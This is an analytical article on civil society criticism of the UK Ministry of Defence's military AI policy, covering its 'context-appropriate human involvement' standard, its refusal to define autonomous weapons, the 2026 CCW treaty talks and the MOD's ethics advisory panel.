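# Civil society criticism of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy

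## The 2022 policy and the dispute over "human involvement"

In June 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) published a strategy for adopting artificial intelligence across the armed forces and a policy on how to do so responsibly. Campaign groups, academics and think-tank researchers have disputed both ever since. Much of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems. The UK has no official definition of the term, but it commonly means weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The MOD requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that find and attack targets. Its critics want a firmer rule, and the wording leaves it unclear which weapons, if any, the MOD would rule out.

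### The two documents

The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) sets out the MOD's programme for adopting AI. Its four objectives are to become an "AI ready" organisation, to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British firms and universities that supply it, and to influence how AI develops worldwide. The planned uses range from the back office to the front line. The strategy also describes the first use of AI on a British Army operation, in Estonia in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning system that processed data on the terrain and surroundings so that they could plan faster.

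The strategy deals with human control briefly, stating that the right level of oversight "will vary" with the design of the system, the mission and the circumstances. The MOD made one fixed commitment, promising that human political control of the UK's nuclear weapons will hold "at all times", whatever use the UK makes of AI in its strategic systems.

The companion document, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is the one the critics quote most. The MOD starts there from a comparison with electricity. People who plan a large new system begin with what they want it to do, and they deal with electrical safety as they design and build it. The MOD wants its staff to treat AI the same way, without discarding ideas at the drawing board. Five ethical principles then apply to every use. The MOD drew them up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, after consulting more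 than 100 experts over 18 months:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's effects on everyone it touches, including the people it targets, over its whole life.
- Responsibility: named people must answer for what a system does, and it must be clear how humans control it.
- Understanding: those who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role, and the MOD must be able to audit either the system or its outputs.
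- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended harms, such as those from skewed training data, and reduce them.
- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and testing must continue as it learns or moves to a new setting.

In the 2022 policy's annex on lethal autonomous weapons, the MOD says that the UK has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. It opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", arguing that nobody could use them lawfully. It also prefers shared norms and good practice to an agreed technical definition of autonomy, which later put it at odds with a House of Lords inquiry and with campaigners at the UN treaty talks.

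The annex in effect defines "fully autonomous" weapons as those that lack context-appropriate human involvement, so the strength of the pledge not to build them depends on what counts as such involvement. Its use of "lifecycle" covers design and testing as well as use, so some of the required involvement can happen long before anyone fires a weapon.

### The critics and the law

Drone Wars UK is a small research and campaign group that tracks British armed drones and, increasingly, military AI. It wants the UK to help build international controls on autonomous weapons, including a treaty, and to consider restraints of its own. Article 36, a disarmament organisation that brought the term "meaningful human control" into the diplomatic debate in 2013, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Its co-founder Richard Moyes sat on the MOD's ethics advisory panel in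 2022. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that Article 36 helped to found, campaigns for the same kind of treaty.

Action on Armed Violence approaches military AI through its work recording the casualties of explosive weapons. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticised the secrecy around British military AI, the reliance on private contractors and the weak safeguards. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) added a complaint particular to his organisation, that the MOD is planning for autonomous targeting while failing to record the civilian harm its operations cause.

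Both sides appeal to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions, such as checking what the target is. These duties require judgements about a particular attack at a particular time.

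A weapons review happens earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group is named, requires the state to determine whether the weapon's use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The MOD relies heavily on these reviews, and its 2022 policy cites them to assure the public that British weapons are lawful. They are a real check, but a review can find a missile lawful in general without settling whether a commander may fire it at a particular village on a particular afternoon. The dispute over human involvement is mostly about that second judgement.

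### What the phrase allows

The 2022 policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, which the MOD then says could mean either real-time supervision by a person or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". Three weapons illustrate how broad the second option is.

The Phalanx gun on Royal Navy ships is an automatic missile defence. In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire, because a sailor could not react in time. The crew switch it on, set its limits and switch it off. The MOD clearly regards this as acceptable, since the policy's own example is a ship that must defend itself against hypersonic weapons. Meaningful human control, the campaigners' standard, requires a person to understand and decide on each use of force. On a very literal reading, Phalanx fails this standard because nobody approves each burst. But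 campaigners have mostly not objected to such systems, and reasonably, since the targets are missiles, the danger zone is the air and sea around one ship, and the officer who switches the gun on knows more or less exactly what it will shoot at.

A drone whose operator approves each strike easily meets the MOD's wording. It also meets the campaigners' wording if the operator can see what the target is, has time to think and is free to refuse. An operator who has a few seconds to accept a computer's suggestion may be approving in name only. That worry is central to the argument over Project Asgard, the Army's AI targeting system.

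The two standards give different results for a drone released to search an area for a type of target. An officer might send one to patrol a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The officer has set the operational parameters by choosing the area, the time and the class of target, so the drone can meet the MOD's standard if it passes legal review and somebody takes responsibility for it. Yet nobody has decided to attack the particular vehicle it hits. That vehicle may have been in an empty field when the drone took off, but an hour later it may be parked beside a clinic, or its crew may be trying to surrender. Campaigners want meaningful human control to prevent such attacks, or at least to confine them to places and periods so limited that the officer can foresee the result. The MOD has published no such limits, and its wording would also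 cover a square 100 kilometres on each side and a two-day patrol if the department judged that appropriate.

### The charge of emptiness

In *Fine words, Few assurances*, a short paper from December 2022 on both MOD documents, Drone Wars UK argued that a machine that takes life crosses an ethical and legal line because it lacks the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians in a moving battle or to weigh the proportionality of an attack. The group expected autonomy to arrive first in low-risk, closely supervised work such as logistics, then spread to weapons as supervision decreased. It also rejected the government's argument that controls would hold back research, pointing out that states control encryption and much of nuclear, biological and chemical science, yet civilian research in those fields continues.

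Drone Wars UK argued that the MOD had recognised the hazards but that its response was "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". It said the department could now use its published ethical principles as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" whenever anyone questioned a particular use of AI. It saw an underlying deep conflict between the government's professed democratic values and a "technocratic impulse to race forward with AI at all costs".

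The claim that machines can never make the necessary distinctions is a forecast about technology, and it is probably wrong for some targets. Software can tell a warship from a fishing boat, perhaps more reliably than a tired sailor can. Proportionality is a harder problem, since it means weighing lives against a military advantage that the machine may have no information about. The forecast that autonomy would move from logistics to weapons has held up better, as less than four years later the government was budgeting for dozens of armed autonomous drones.

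Drone Wars UK compared the MOD's ethical approach as a whole to a get-out-of-jail-free card. The comparison fits the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", taken alone, even better. Every weapon has some human involvement because people design it, set it up and launch it, and the MOD itself decides how much the context requires. It is hard to think of a weapon a competent military would want that this wording would prohibit.

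The 2022 policy as a whole has more substance than its slogan, and a sympathetic reader would start with the responsibility principle. Under it, the senior person answerable for a system should not accept it for use unless satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". An officer who could not predict what the searching drone would attack, or could not recall it, would therefore have grounds to refuse it. The MOD also states that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more capability, and it makes teams of humans and machines its default. However, the MOD applies all these safeguards to itself, case by case, and has published no threshold against which outsiders could check the result. The policy may well restrain a conscientious officer, but it gives members of Parliament and campaigners very little to hold the department to.

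### Why the MOD wants flexible wording

The MOD gives two main reasons in the 2022 policy. First, a rule that a person must always supervise in real time could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" when a system has to act fast, as on the ship under hypersonic attack. Second, technology moves quickly, so limits fixed in advance would tend to be arbitrary and soon out of date. The MOD would rather judge each system on its purpose and setting, through the same legal and safety processes that govern other weapons.

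The argument from speed defeats a rule that a human must approve every shot, but it is much weaker against the minimum standard most campaigners want. Such a standard could exempt defence against incoming missiles and still limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, or forbid it to target people. The MOD used missile defence, the easiest case for flexibility, to justify a policy that is equally flexible in the hardest cases.

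The worry about obsolescence has more force. A rule that named particular kinds of software or sensor would become outdated, as the MOD fears, but a rule about what the commander must know before releasing the weapon would not, because it does not depend on how the weapon works. The department has also shown that it can write a fixed rule, since its promise on nuclear weapons is not qualified by "context-appropriate". In the annex, it accepts that some characteristics would make it impossible for a system to comply with humanitarian law and calls it "key" to set them out, but it lists none. Its reasons therefore explain why the standard is flexible, but not why it sets no minimum.

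### The human role in 2026

This dispute became prominent in British defence politics around the start of June 2026. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons, and some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper after a drone industry summit in Riga that there must be a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike. But he said the UK also needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about keeping one in. He added that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them".

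Carns insisted that all this was consistent with existing policy, and on the text he was largely right. The 2022 policy never required a person to choose or approve every target, so strikes without individual approval, the subject of the headline, were always possible under it, though removing human involvement altogether would break the policy. In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted by the Financial Times, the government said that no state should develop weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. Carns's remarks do not contradict that statement. But the critics have a good point that if a minister can talk of taking the human out of the loop and remain within the policy, it guarantees less than many people would assume.

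The lawyers the Financial Times consulted similarly concluded that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, nevertheless warned that removing them could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Foreseeability is the main problem with drones that search for their own targets, and weapons of roughly that kind are now in use. Ukraine's Saker Scout looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If so, the weapons attacked a target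 in a friendly country even though a person had set their parameters.

A month later, MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on an aviation website, said the change had already happened. According to the article, the government's new spending plan contained a line allowing some future weapons to make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. Neither *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which the government launched on 30 June, nor the government's press release, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, contains such a line. The closest passage in the plan describes Proteus, an experimental uncrewed helicopter for hunting submarines, which the MOD says can "make decisions, and act independently". The passage does not mention the release of weapons.

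Under the plan, the MOD will spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems in four years. That includes £220 million for Project NYX, which is to provide up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030 to work alongside Apache helicopters. A new team called Taskforce RAID has £100 million for AI projects, including swarms of uncrewed systems. The MOD does not say in the plan who must approve a strike by any of these weapons, and it does not repeat the 2022 wording on human involvement. It instead promises a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use. The plan therefore neither loosened nor confirmed the 2022 rule. The MOD committed the funds before settling the rules, as Drone Wars UK had complained it was doing in 2022.

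The February 2026 MOD legal review that some accounts mention is a call for evidence on regulation, titled *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026). The MOD wants this regulation to be "as permissive and simple as possible" so that it can field equipment quickly. According to the *Call for evidence* notice (2026) from the trade association techUK, the review covers safety-related and operational regulations, from development and testing through to deployment. The UK Defence Journal reported in *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* that when the shadow defence secretary asked in July about delays to drone testing, the minister Luke Pollard pointed to this review and spoke of easing the burden on industry. Because the review covers deployment, it could affect how British forces use autonomous weapons, but its published terms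 do not reopen humanitarian law or the 2022 standard.

The people in charge have since changed. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a survey from September, reports that John Healey resigned as defence secretary, Dan Jarvis replaced him, Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis, and Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister. Jarvis signed the foreword to the investment plan, but the promised frameworks on responsible use now fall to Streeting.

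## Whether the UK should define autonomous weapons and support a treaty

The UK now declines to define autonomous weapons, though it has done so before. In a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, which it later withdrew, the MOD reserved the term "fully autonomous weapon systems" for machines that could understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight or control. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, sent to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023, Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, argued that any new definition should leave out this language. He said that it set a technical bar so high that perhaps no machine could reach it, and that it differed from the definitions many other states use, which made it harder for the UK to lead international talks. Watts cited older criticism from a 2018 report by a Lords committee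 on AI and from a briefing that Article 36 published in April 2016, when earlier MOD doctrine used similar language.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, would not have counted as fully autonomous under the old British definition, because it cannot understand what its commander is trying to achieve. It is a loitering munition, a drone designed to fly over an area until it finds an enemy radar and then attack it. A government using the British definition could have built the Harpy while promising never to build a fully autonomous weapon. A US Department of Defense directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, uses a simpler test, which is whether a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A Harpy left to search by itself easily meets that test.

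A definition determines which weapons a ban, a treaty or a minister's promise covers. The MOD stated in air doctrine updated in November 2022 that the UK has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and does not intend to develop any. Watts asked for clarification because the British military had ordered the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition that fits in a soldier's backpack. According to the manufacturer, an operator approves each strike and can call it off if, say, a civilian walks into the area. But company officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Whether the MOD's statement would rule out a software update that enabled such missions depends on what "autonomous" means.

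Watts wanted the UK to adopt something close to the American definition, though he did not think it would settle the argument over human control. The US directive containing that definition also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard he called ambiguous and possibly elastic. This standard is about as loose as the British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", so a state can define autonomous weapons precisely and still leave itself plenty of room in how it uses them.

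### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, including Watts's. It concluded in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, that the MOD's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality". The committee wanted the government to state more precisely what it was permitting, but did not oppose military AI itself.

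The committee found that the lack of a definition made it harder for the UK to set meaningful policy and to take a full part in international talks. Other states had written flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw "no good reason" why the UK could not. It proposed a definition of "fully" autonomous weapon systems similar to the American one, covering systems that, once switched on, can find, choose and lethally attack targets without further action by an operator. It defined "partially" autonomous systems as those with some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or intercepting a target.

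The second definition is very broad. Many weapons already in service have some autonomy in identifying or intercepting a target, so a rule that applied to all "partially" autonomous weapons would cover far more than the drones that worry campaigners. The first definition is much narrower, although it might well include a ship's missile defence in automatic mode. Neither definition would have banned anything by itself.

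The committee also asked the government to build human control into every stage of a system's life, from design to deployment, and especially into the selection and attack of targets. It accepted that a minimum level of human control would be hard to set, because it depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator understands it, and where, when and for how long it operates. For weapons that keep learning after deployment, the committee wanted the government to set thresholds that would trigger a new weapons review. It also called for swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" to prohibit systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and wanted the UK to lead the effort.

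### The government's reply

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024), the government declined to adopt any official or working definition of autonomous weapons "at this time". It said this was mainly because there was a strong tendency in debates about these weapons to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. It called this "a threat to UK Defence interests" that came at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine.

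It also objected on technical grounds that the Lords definitions depend on what a weapon could do at one point in its life, regardless of the controls its users apply. A ban might therefore cover a system that its operators never allowed to act autonomously, because of its "underlying system potential".

As for a treaty, the government maintained that international humanitarian law already provides an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and prohibits the irresponsible conduct that concerned the committee. It warned that adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe weapons of their own. It named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, as the right forum for any negotiations. It also listed the UK's work there, including draft articles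 it co-sponsored in March 2023 on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully.

The government was more accommodating about human control, at least in its wording. It committed itself to "meaningful human control", the campaigners' own phrase, but in effect kept its own standard by saying that the UK would achieve this "through context-appropriate human involvement". It suggested that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. The government also agreed that a new weapons review would be appropriate after an update that materially changed a weapon, but it set no threshold.

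### Weighing the refusal

The point about system potential is a good one. An operator approves each Switchblade strike, but the maker thinks the weapon could work without an operator, so a definition based on capability might cover it however soldiers actually used it. Drafters could instead regulate use, for example with a rule that applies whenever a weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that target. Outsiders generally cannot verify what part the operator played in a strike, however, as Watts found when he catalogued air defence systems and loitering munitions from public sources. This is a serious problem for enforcing a treaty, but a much weaker reason for a government not to define its own terms.

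The fear that a definition would lead to a ban is less convincing. The United States has had an official definition since 2012, and 14 years later it was still successfully resisting a binding treaty. States that want a ban can write their own definition, as any negotiation would require, and the UK would have more influence over the wording if it proposed one.

The government's two main claims are also in tension. If existing law already prohibits every irresponsible use of autonomous weapons, a treaty that restated the law would not restrict the UK any further. A treaty could threaten British defence interests only by forbidding something the law now allows. Campaigners do want new prohibitions, particularly a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The government is entitled to oppose such a ban, but then the dispute is over which lawful weapons the UK wants to keep available, and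 in its reply the government did not identify any beyond the general category of "defensive capabilities".

Drone Wars UK argued in 2022 that controls on dangerous science have left civilian research intact. This responds fairly well to the worry that controls would harm research. It is a weaker response to a government that wants autonomous weapons, because the controls on chemical weapons were meant to deprive states of those weapons.

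The remaining argument against a treaty is that Russia would ignore it while Britain obeyed it. The record on landmines partly supports both sides. In a working paper for a CCW meeting in November 2025, the United Kingdom (2025) described the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as "a crucial part of the humanitarian disarmament architecture" and promised to go on urging others to join. Russia belongs to neither, so the UK does not think that a weapons ban is worthless without Russia. But several of Russia's neighbours were leaving the landmine treaty that year because they felt they could no longer accept its restrictions. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, was one of them. Its concern about Russia did not stop it from joining the states calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons in September 2025, a call the UK did not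 join.

### The campaign for negotiations

By then the campaigners' immediate demand was modest. They wanted the UK to agree that a CCW expert group's draft was ready for formal negotiations. Since 2023 the group had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument", an outline of what an agreement might contain, without deciding whether the agreement would be legally binding.

Forty-two states said so in a joint statement on 5 September 2025, including France, Germany and at least a dozen other NATO members. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* sharply criticises the UK for not joining them. The group recalled that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had told the UN General Assembly a year earlier that militaries were using AI "without agreed rules" and that the UK would lead again. It also pointed to a joint statement that the UK helped to lead in New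 York in May 2025, which praised the CCW as the world's best chance of progress. Article 36 thought that statement was meant to stop states from taking the subject to another forum. The group complained that the UK could organise a statement to "stifle discussions" but stayed silent when it had a chance to move them forward.

Article 36 inferred the motive, but the contrast is real, and the September statement required very little. It committed nobody to a particular text, and the draft did not contain the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that Article 36 considers critical. A more charitable explanation is that British diplomats wanted to keep the United States and Russia involved, since any one party can block a decision in the CCW. Two months later, in the same working paper that praised the landmine treaty, the United Kingdom called the draft the group's best opportunity and a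 basis for "further discussions and deliberations", but did not mention negotiations.

Other governments moved faster than the UK towards negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the draft by early September 2026 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The same monitors counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general. The British delegation was, however, among the more frequent speakers at the expert group's session in March.

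Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments in August that the CCW's Review Conference in November would be an "inflection point" because the expert group's mandate was about to expire. The issue attracted little public attention in Britain. On 16 October Parliament's website published a petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, which asks the UK to support a treaty and to ensure meaningful human control over every use of force. An individual, Andy Bailey, created the petition, which names no campaign group as a backer. It had 212 signatures by 4 November and needs 10,000 by 16 April 2027 to oblige the government to respond.

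The UN General Assembly also debates autonomous weapons every year, but its resolutions are not binding. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that the 2025 resolution called on CCW members to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a further resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The UK's votes in this and earlier years are unconfirmed. Even a vote in favour would be weak evidence that the UK supports a treaty, because campaigners count only 130 states as supporters of a binding instrument.

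### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 with a report that every member accepted. The UK set out its position at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The British delegate "warmly" welcomed the report and looked forward to "a new mandate" that would build on it, command broad support and preserve the consensus. The delegate did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate or whether the result should be binding.

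Other delegations were much clearer. Austria, speaking next, complained that a few states had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, and insisted that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing. Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Russia's position is uncomfortably close to what the British government told the Lords in 2024. The UK has gone further than Russia in one respect, by co-sponsoring draft articles on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But if both governments give the same reason for not needing new rules, the UK will struggle to explain why its own flexibility is safer than Russia's.

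The report also weakens the UK's case against defining autonomous weapons. According to the group's chair, the agreed elements include a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapon systems that is meant to remain useful for years. The UK has therefore joined a consensus in Geneva on how to describe these weapons, although it has no official definition of its own. The characterisation does not bind the MOD, but it would be an obvious basis for a UK definition.

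When the conference opened on 16 November, delegates had a proposal to consider from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee. Løvold reported that it provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending in a draft protocol that would be a new binding part of the CCW. A group of seven countries wanted to finish in one year. The mood favoured them at first, judging by the campaigners' midweek announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

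Because decisions required consensus, that majority had much less influence than it seemed to. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which openly favours a treaty, describes the last days in detail. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its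 legal status undecided.

News agencies reported the result more hopefully. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) described an agreement to keep working, though American, Russian and Israeli opposition had weakened it. An AFP report, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), described a first step towards an agreement. Campaigners saw a defeat. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, warned that delay would put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (2026), written for Action on Armed Violence, called the result a failure after 13 years of talks. The campaigners are probably nearer the truth. The new mandate commits states to produce something, which is more than the "forum for discussions" Russia wanted, but any state that blocked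 the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

It is unclear what the UK argued for that week, because delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors. The outcome gave the UK everything it had asked for in September: a new mandate, inside the CCW, with the consensus intact. This shows that British diplomats had not publicly asked for a stronger text, but it does not prove that they worked for a weak one.

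Russia's conduct in Geneva casts doubt on one of the government's arguments from 2024. Ministers had feared that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain Britain, but Russia, the adversary they had most in mind, worked through the night to prevent such an instrument. It evidently expected binding rules to constrain Russia too.

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, without Russia or the United States, and the UK joined both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind the UK and most of its European allies, though not the countries that blocked one in November. But British governments have so far put their diplomatic effort into keeping the subject in the CCW, where Russia has a veto.

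## The ethics advisory panel and the rules for applying the principles

Without a treaty or an official definition, the MOD mostly sets its own limits on British military AI. From 2021 it took outside advice on those limits from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members commented on the five principles before the MOD published them in its 2022 policy. The panel had no power to make decisions. In June 2026 the MOD announced a successor to the panel and, at the same time, exempted a new AI taskforce from some of the department's normal controls.

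### Who sat on the panel

The MOD (2020) wrote the panel's terms of reference before its first meeting. The panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on the department's AI principles, policies and frameworks. It was not a formal board. The Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, was to chair it and then advise ministers on AI ethics himself. Members joined by invitation and gave about two hours a quarter. They could speak publicly about military AI in general terms but could not disclose the panel's discussions, and the MOD did not intend to publish the minutes.

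A membership list from the MOD (2024) has 15 names. Six, including the chair, were senior MOD officials and officers. The outsiders were an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, the head of an analytics company, a technology entrepreneur, a researcher on exchange at the US Department of Defense, four British academics and one campaigner, Richard Moyes of Article 36.

Moyes's seat on the panel let him question officials directly, and it let the MOD say, as it did in 2025, that the panel included "critical perspectives". In return he had to keep what he heard there confidential, although Article 36 continued to criticise British policy in public. He attended four of the six meetings from September 2023 to December 2025. The minutes mostly leave out who said what, so outsiders cannot tell which objections were his.

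### What members asked for and what followed

The members' clearest success was getting the minutes published. Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) reports that Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor of digital ethics who sat on the panel, told the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems that the need for more transparency came up "whenever we meet". In August 2023 Drone Wars UK published papers from the panel's first five meetings, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. The MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023) records that a month later the chair told members the MOD wanted to publish future minutes itself. The MOD's minutes for January 2024 attribute the change to the Lords' recommendations and the department's own commitment to openness. Drone Wars UK probably deserves some credit too, since its release had already made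 it pointless to keep the early meetings secret.

Members had less success when they asked for power. Taddeo proposed an ethics board with more authority than the panel. The board could decide how far a project was allowed to fall short of an ethical requirement, depending on the risk. In January 2024 officials said they were considering what to learn from her paper. The minutes of the next four meetings do not mention the board.

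In May 2024 officials asked the panel how the MOD should handle AI in "urgent capability requirements", its fast process for buying equipment that forces need immediately. According to the MOD's minutes, members saw the attraction of agile purchasing but said it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. They also warned that ethical risk assessments could become a tick-box exercise.

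At its tenth meeting, in February 2025, the panel discussed agentic AI, meaning software that can plan and take actions towards a goal. Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk. The MOD's minutes record a plan to bring the panel an analysis of how defence organisations were applying the ethics rules. But the panel did not meet again until 3 December, and by then the MOD had published the analysis.

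Officials told the December meeting that defence had gone through "significant changes" since February, including a reorganisation that had left the panel's future chair unconfirmed. The chief scientific adviser stood in as chair. Members complained that the Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 plan for the armed forces, had paid too little attention to the MOD's part in shaping law and norms on military AI. They asked to meet more often, and the chair promised a schedule, according to the MOD's minutes for December 2025. They also urged the department to consider the ethical risks of *not* using AI.

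### Drone Wars UK's criticism

In August 2023, Drone Wars UK concluded from the early papers that work on ethical guidance was moving "at a snail's pace" while the weapons and software programmes went ahead. Thirty months after the panel first met, MOD staff still had no framework for applying the principles. The chair had passed from the Permanent Secretary to his deputy and then to a director general, and more than nine months separated the fourth and fifth meetings. Drone Wars UK took this as a sign that senior officials were losing interest.

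The complaint about guidance was justified. One panel member had said in April 2023 that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". The inference about senior officials was premature, because the Second Permanent Secretary soon resumed chairing the panel, which met every four or five months until February 2025. The long gap that followed fits the criticism better than anything that had happened by 2023.

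In July 2022, a panel member argued that "principles couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK replied that principles which don't obstruct unethical conduct are "meaningless and pointless". That is hard to dispute as a statement about rules, but the MOD had blacked out part of the discussion, and the member may have meant that engineers who see ethics as a nuisance will try to get round it. Members made a similar argument in December 2025, when they called ethics an "enabler" because clear boundaries let people act with confidence. This is sensible as long as the boundaries sometimes stop a project, but the minutes contain no example of that happening.

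An advisory panel can improve a draft, ask awkward questions and make it embarrassing for officials to ignore a known problem, but it cannot halt a project or advise on one it has not been shown. The examples officials brought to the panel included a surveillance project, a command-and-control project and a tool for predicting where personnel would be redeployed. One member, Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth, presented his own university research on a drone to help medics assess the wounded. None of these is a weapon, and the minutes do not mention Project Asgard, although an outside speaker discussed AI targeting in general at the December 2025 meeting.

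Taddeo had acknowledged these limits, telling the Lords that a 90-minute discussion "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues and that she hoped nobody would think the panel was enough to ensure ethical behaviour. She wanted other bodies to have "a stick" to veto or review operations. A veto over operations would be hard for part-time outsiders to exercise, because they lack the time and the access to secret material. A power to call in high-risk projects before they enter service would be more practical, and her proposed board came close to that.

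### Joint Service Publication 936

Drone Wars UK had called the missing guidance an "acid test" of the MOD's commitment to ethical AI. The department issued it as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, to staff in spring 2024 and to the public that November. It applies across defence, to both autonomous machines and purely digital systems, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

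Every team that develops or uses AI must assess the ethical risks. In September 2024, a government scientist showed the panel how a toolkit would help with this, and the MOD's minutes of the meeting describe the steps. A team first sets out the project's benefits, its ethical risks and ways to reduce them, then scores the risks by likelihood and impact. If the score is medium or higher, the team should consult specialists and other people with a stake in the project. If it is high or very high, someone more senior must approve the project, with support from ethics experts. The team keeps a log of the risks and what it has done about them. A program that predicts when lorries need repair would presumably score too low to need consultation or senior approval, whereas software that picks out targets for a drone ought to need both.

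The first step is the weak point because the people who want the system also produce the score that determines how much scrutiny it gets. Panel members asked who would keep the log up to date and where the MOD would find enough experts to help.

Each of the MOD's main organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that it has suitable procedures and submit a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the MOD's first report on these officers' work, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for deploying them, so a decision not to field a dangerous drone would fall to someone else.

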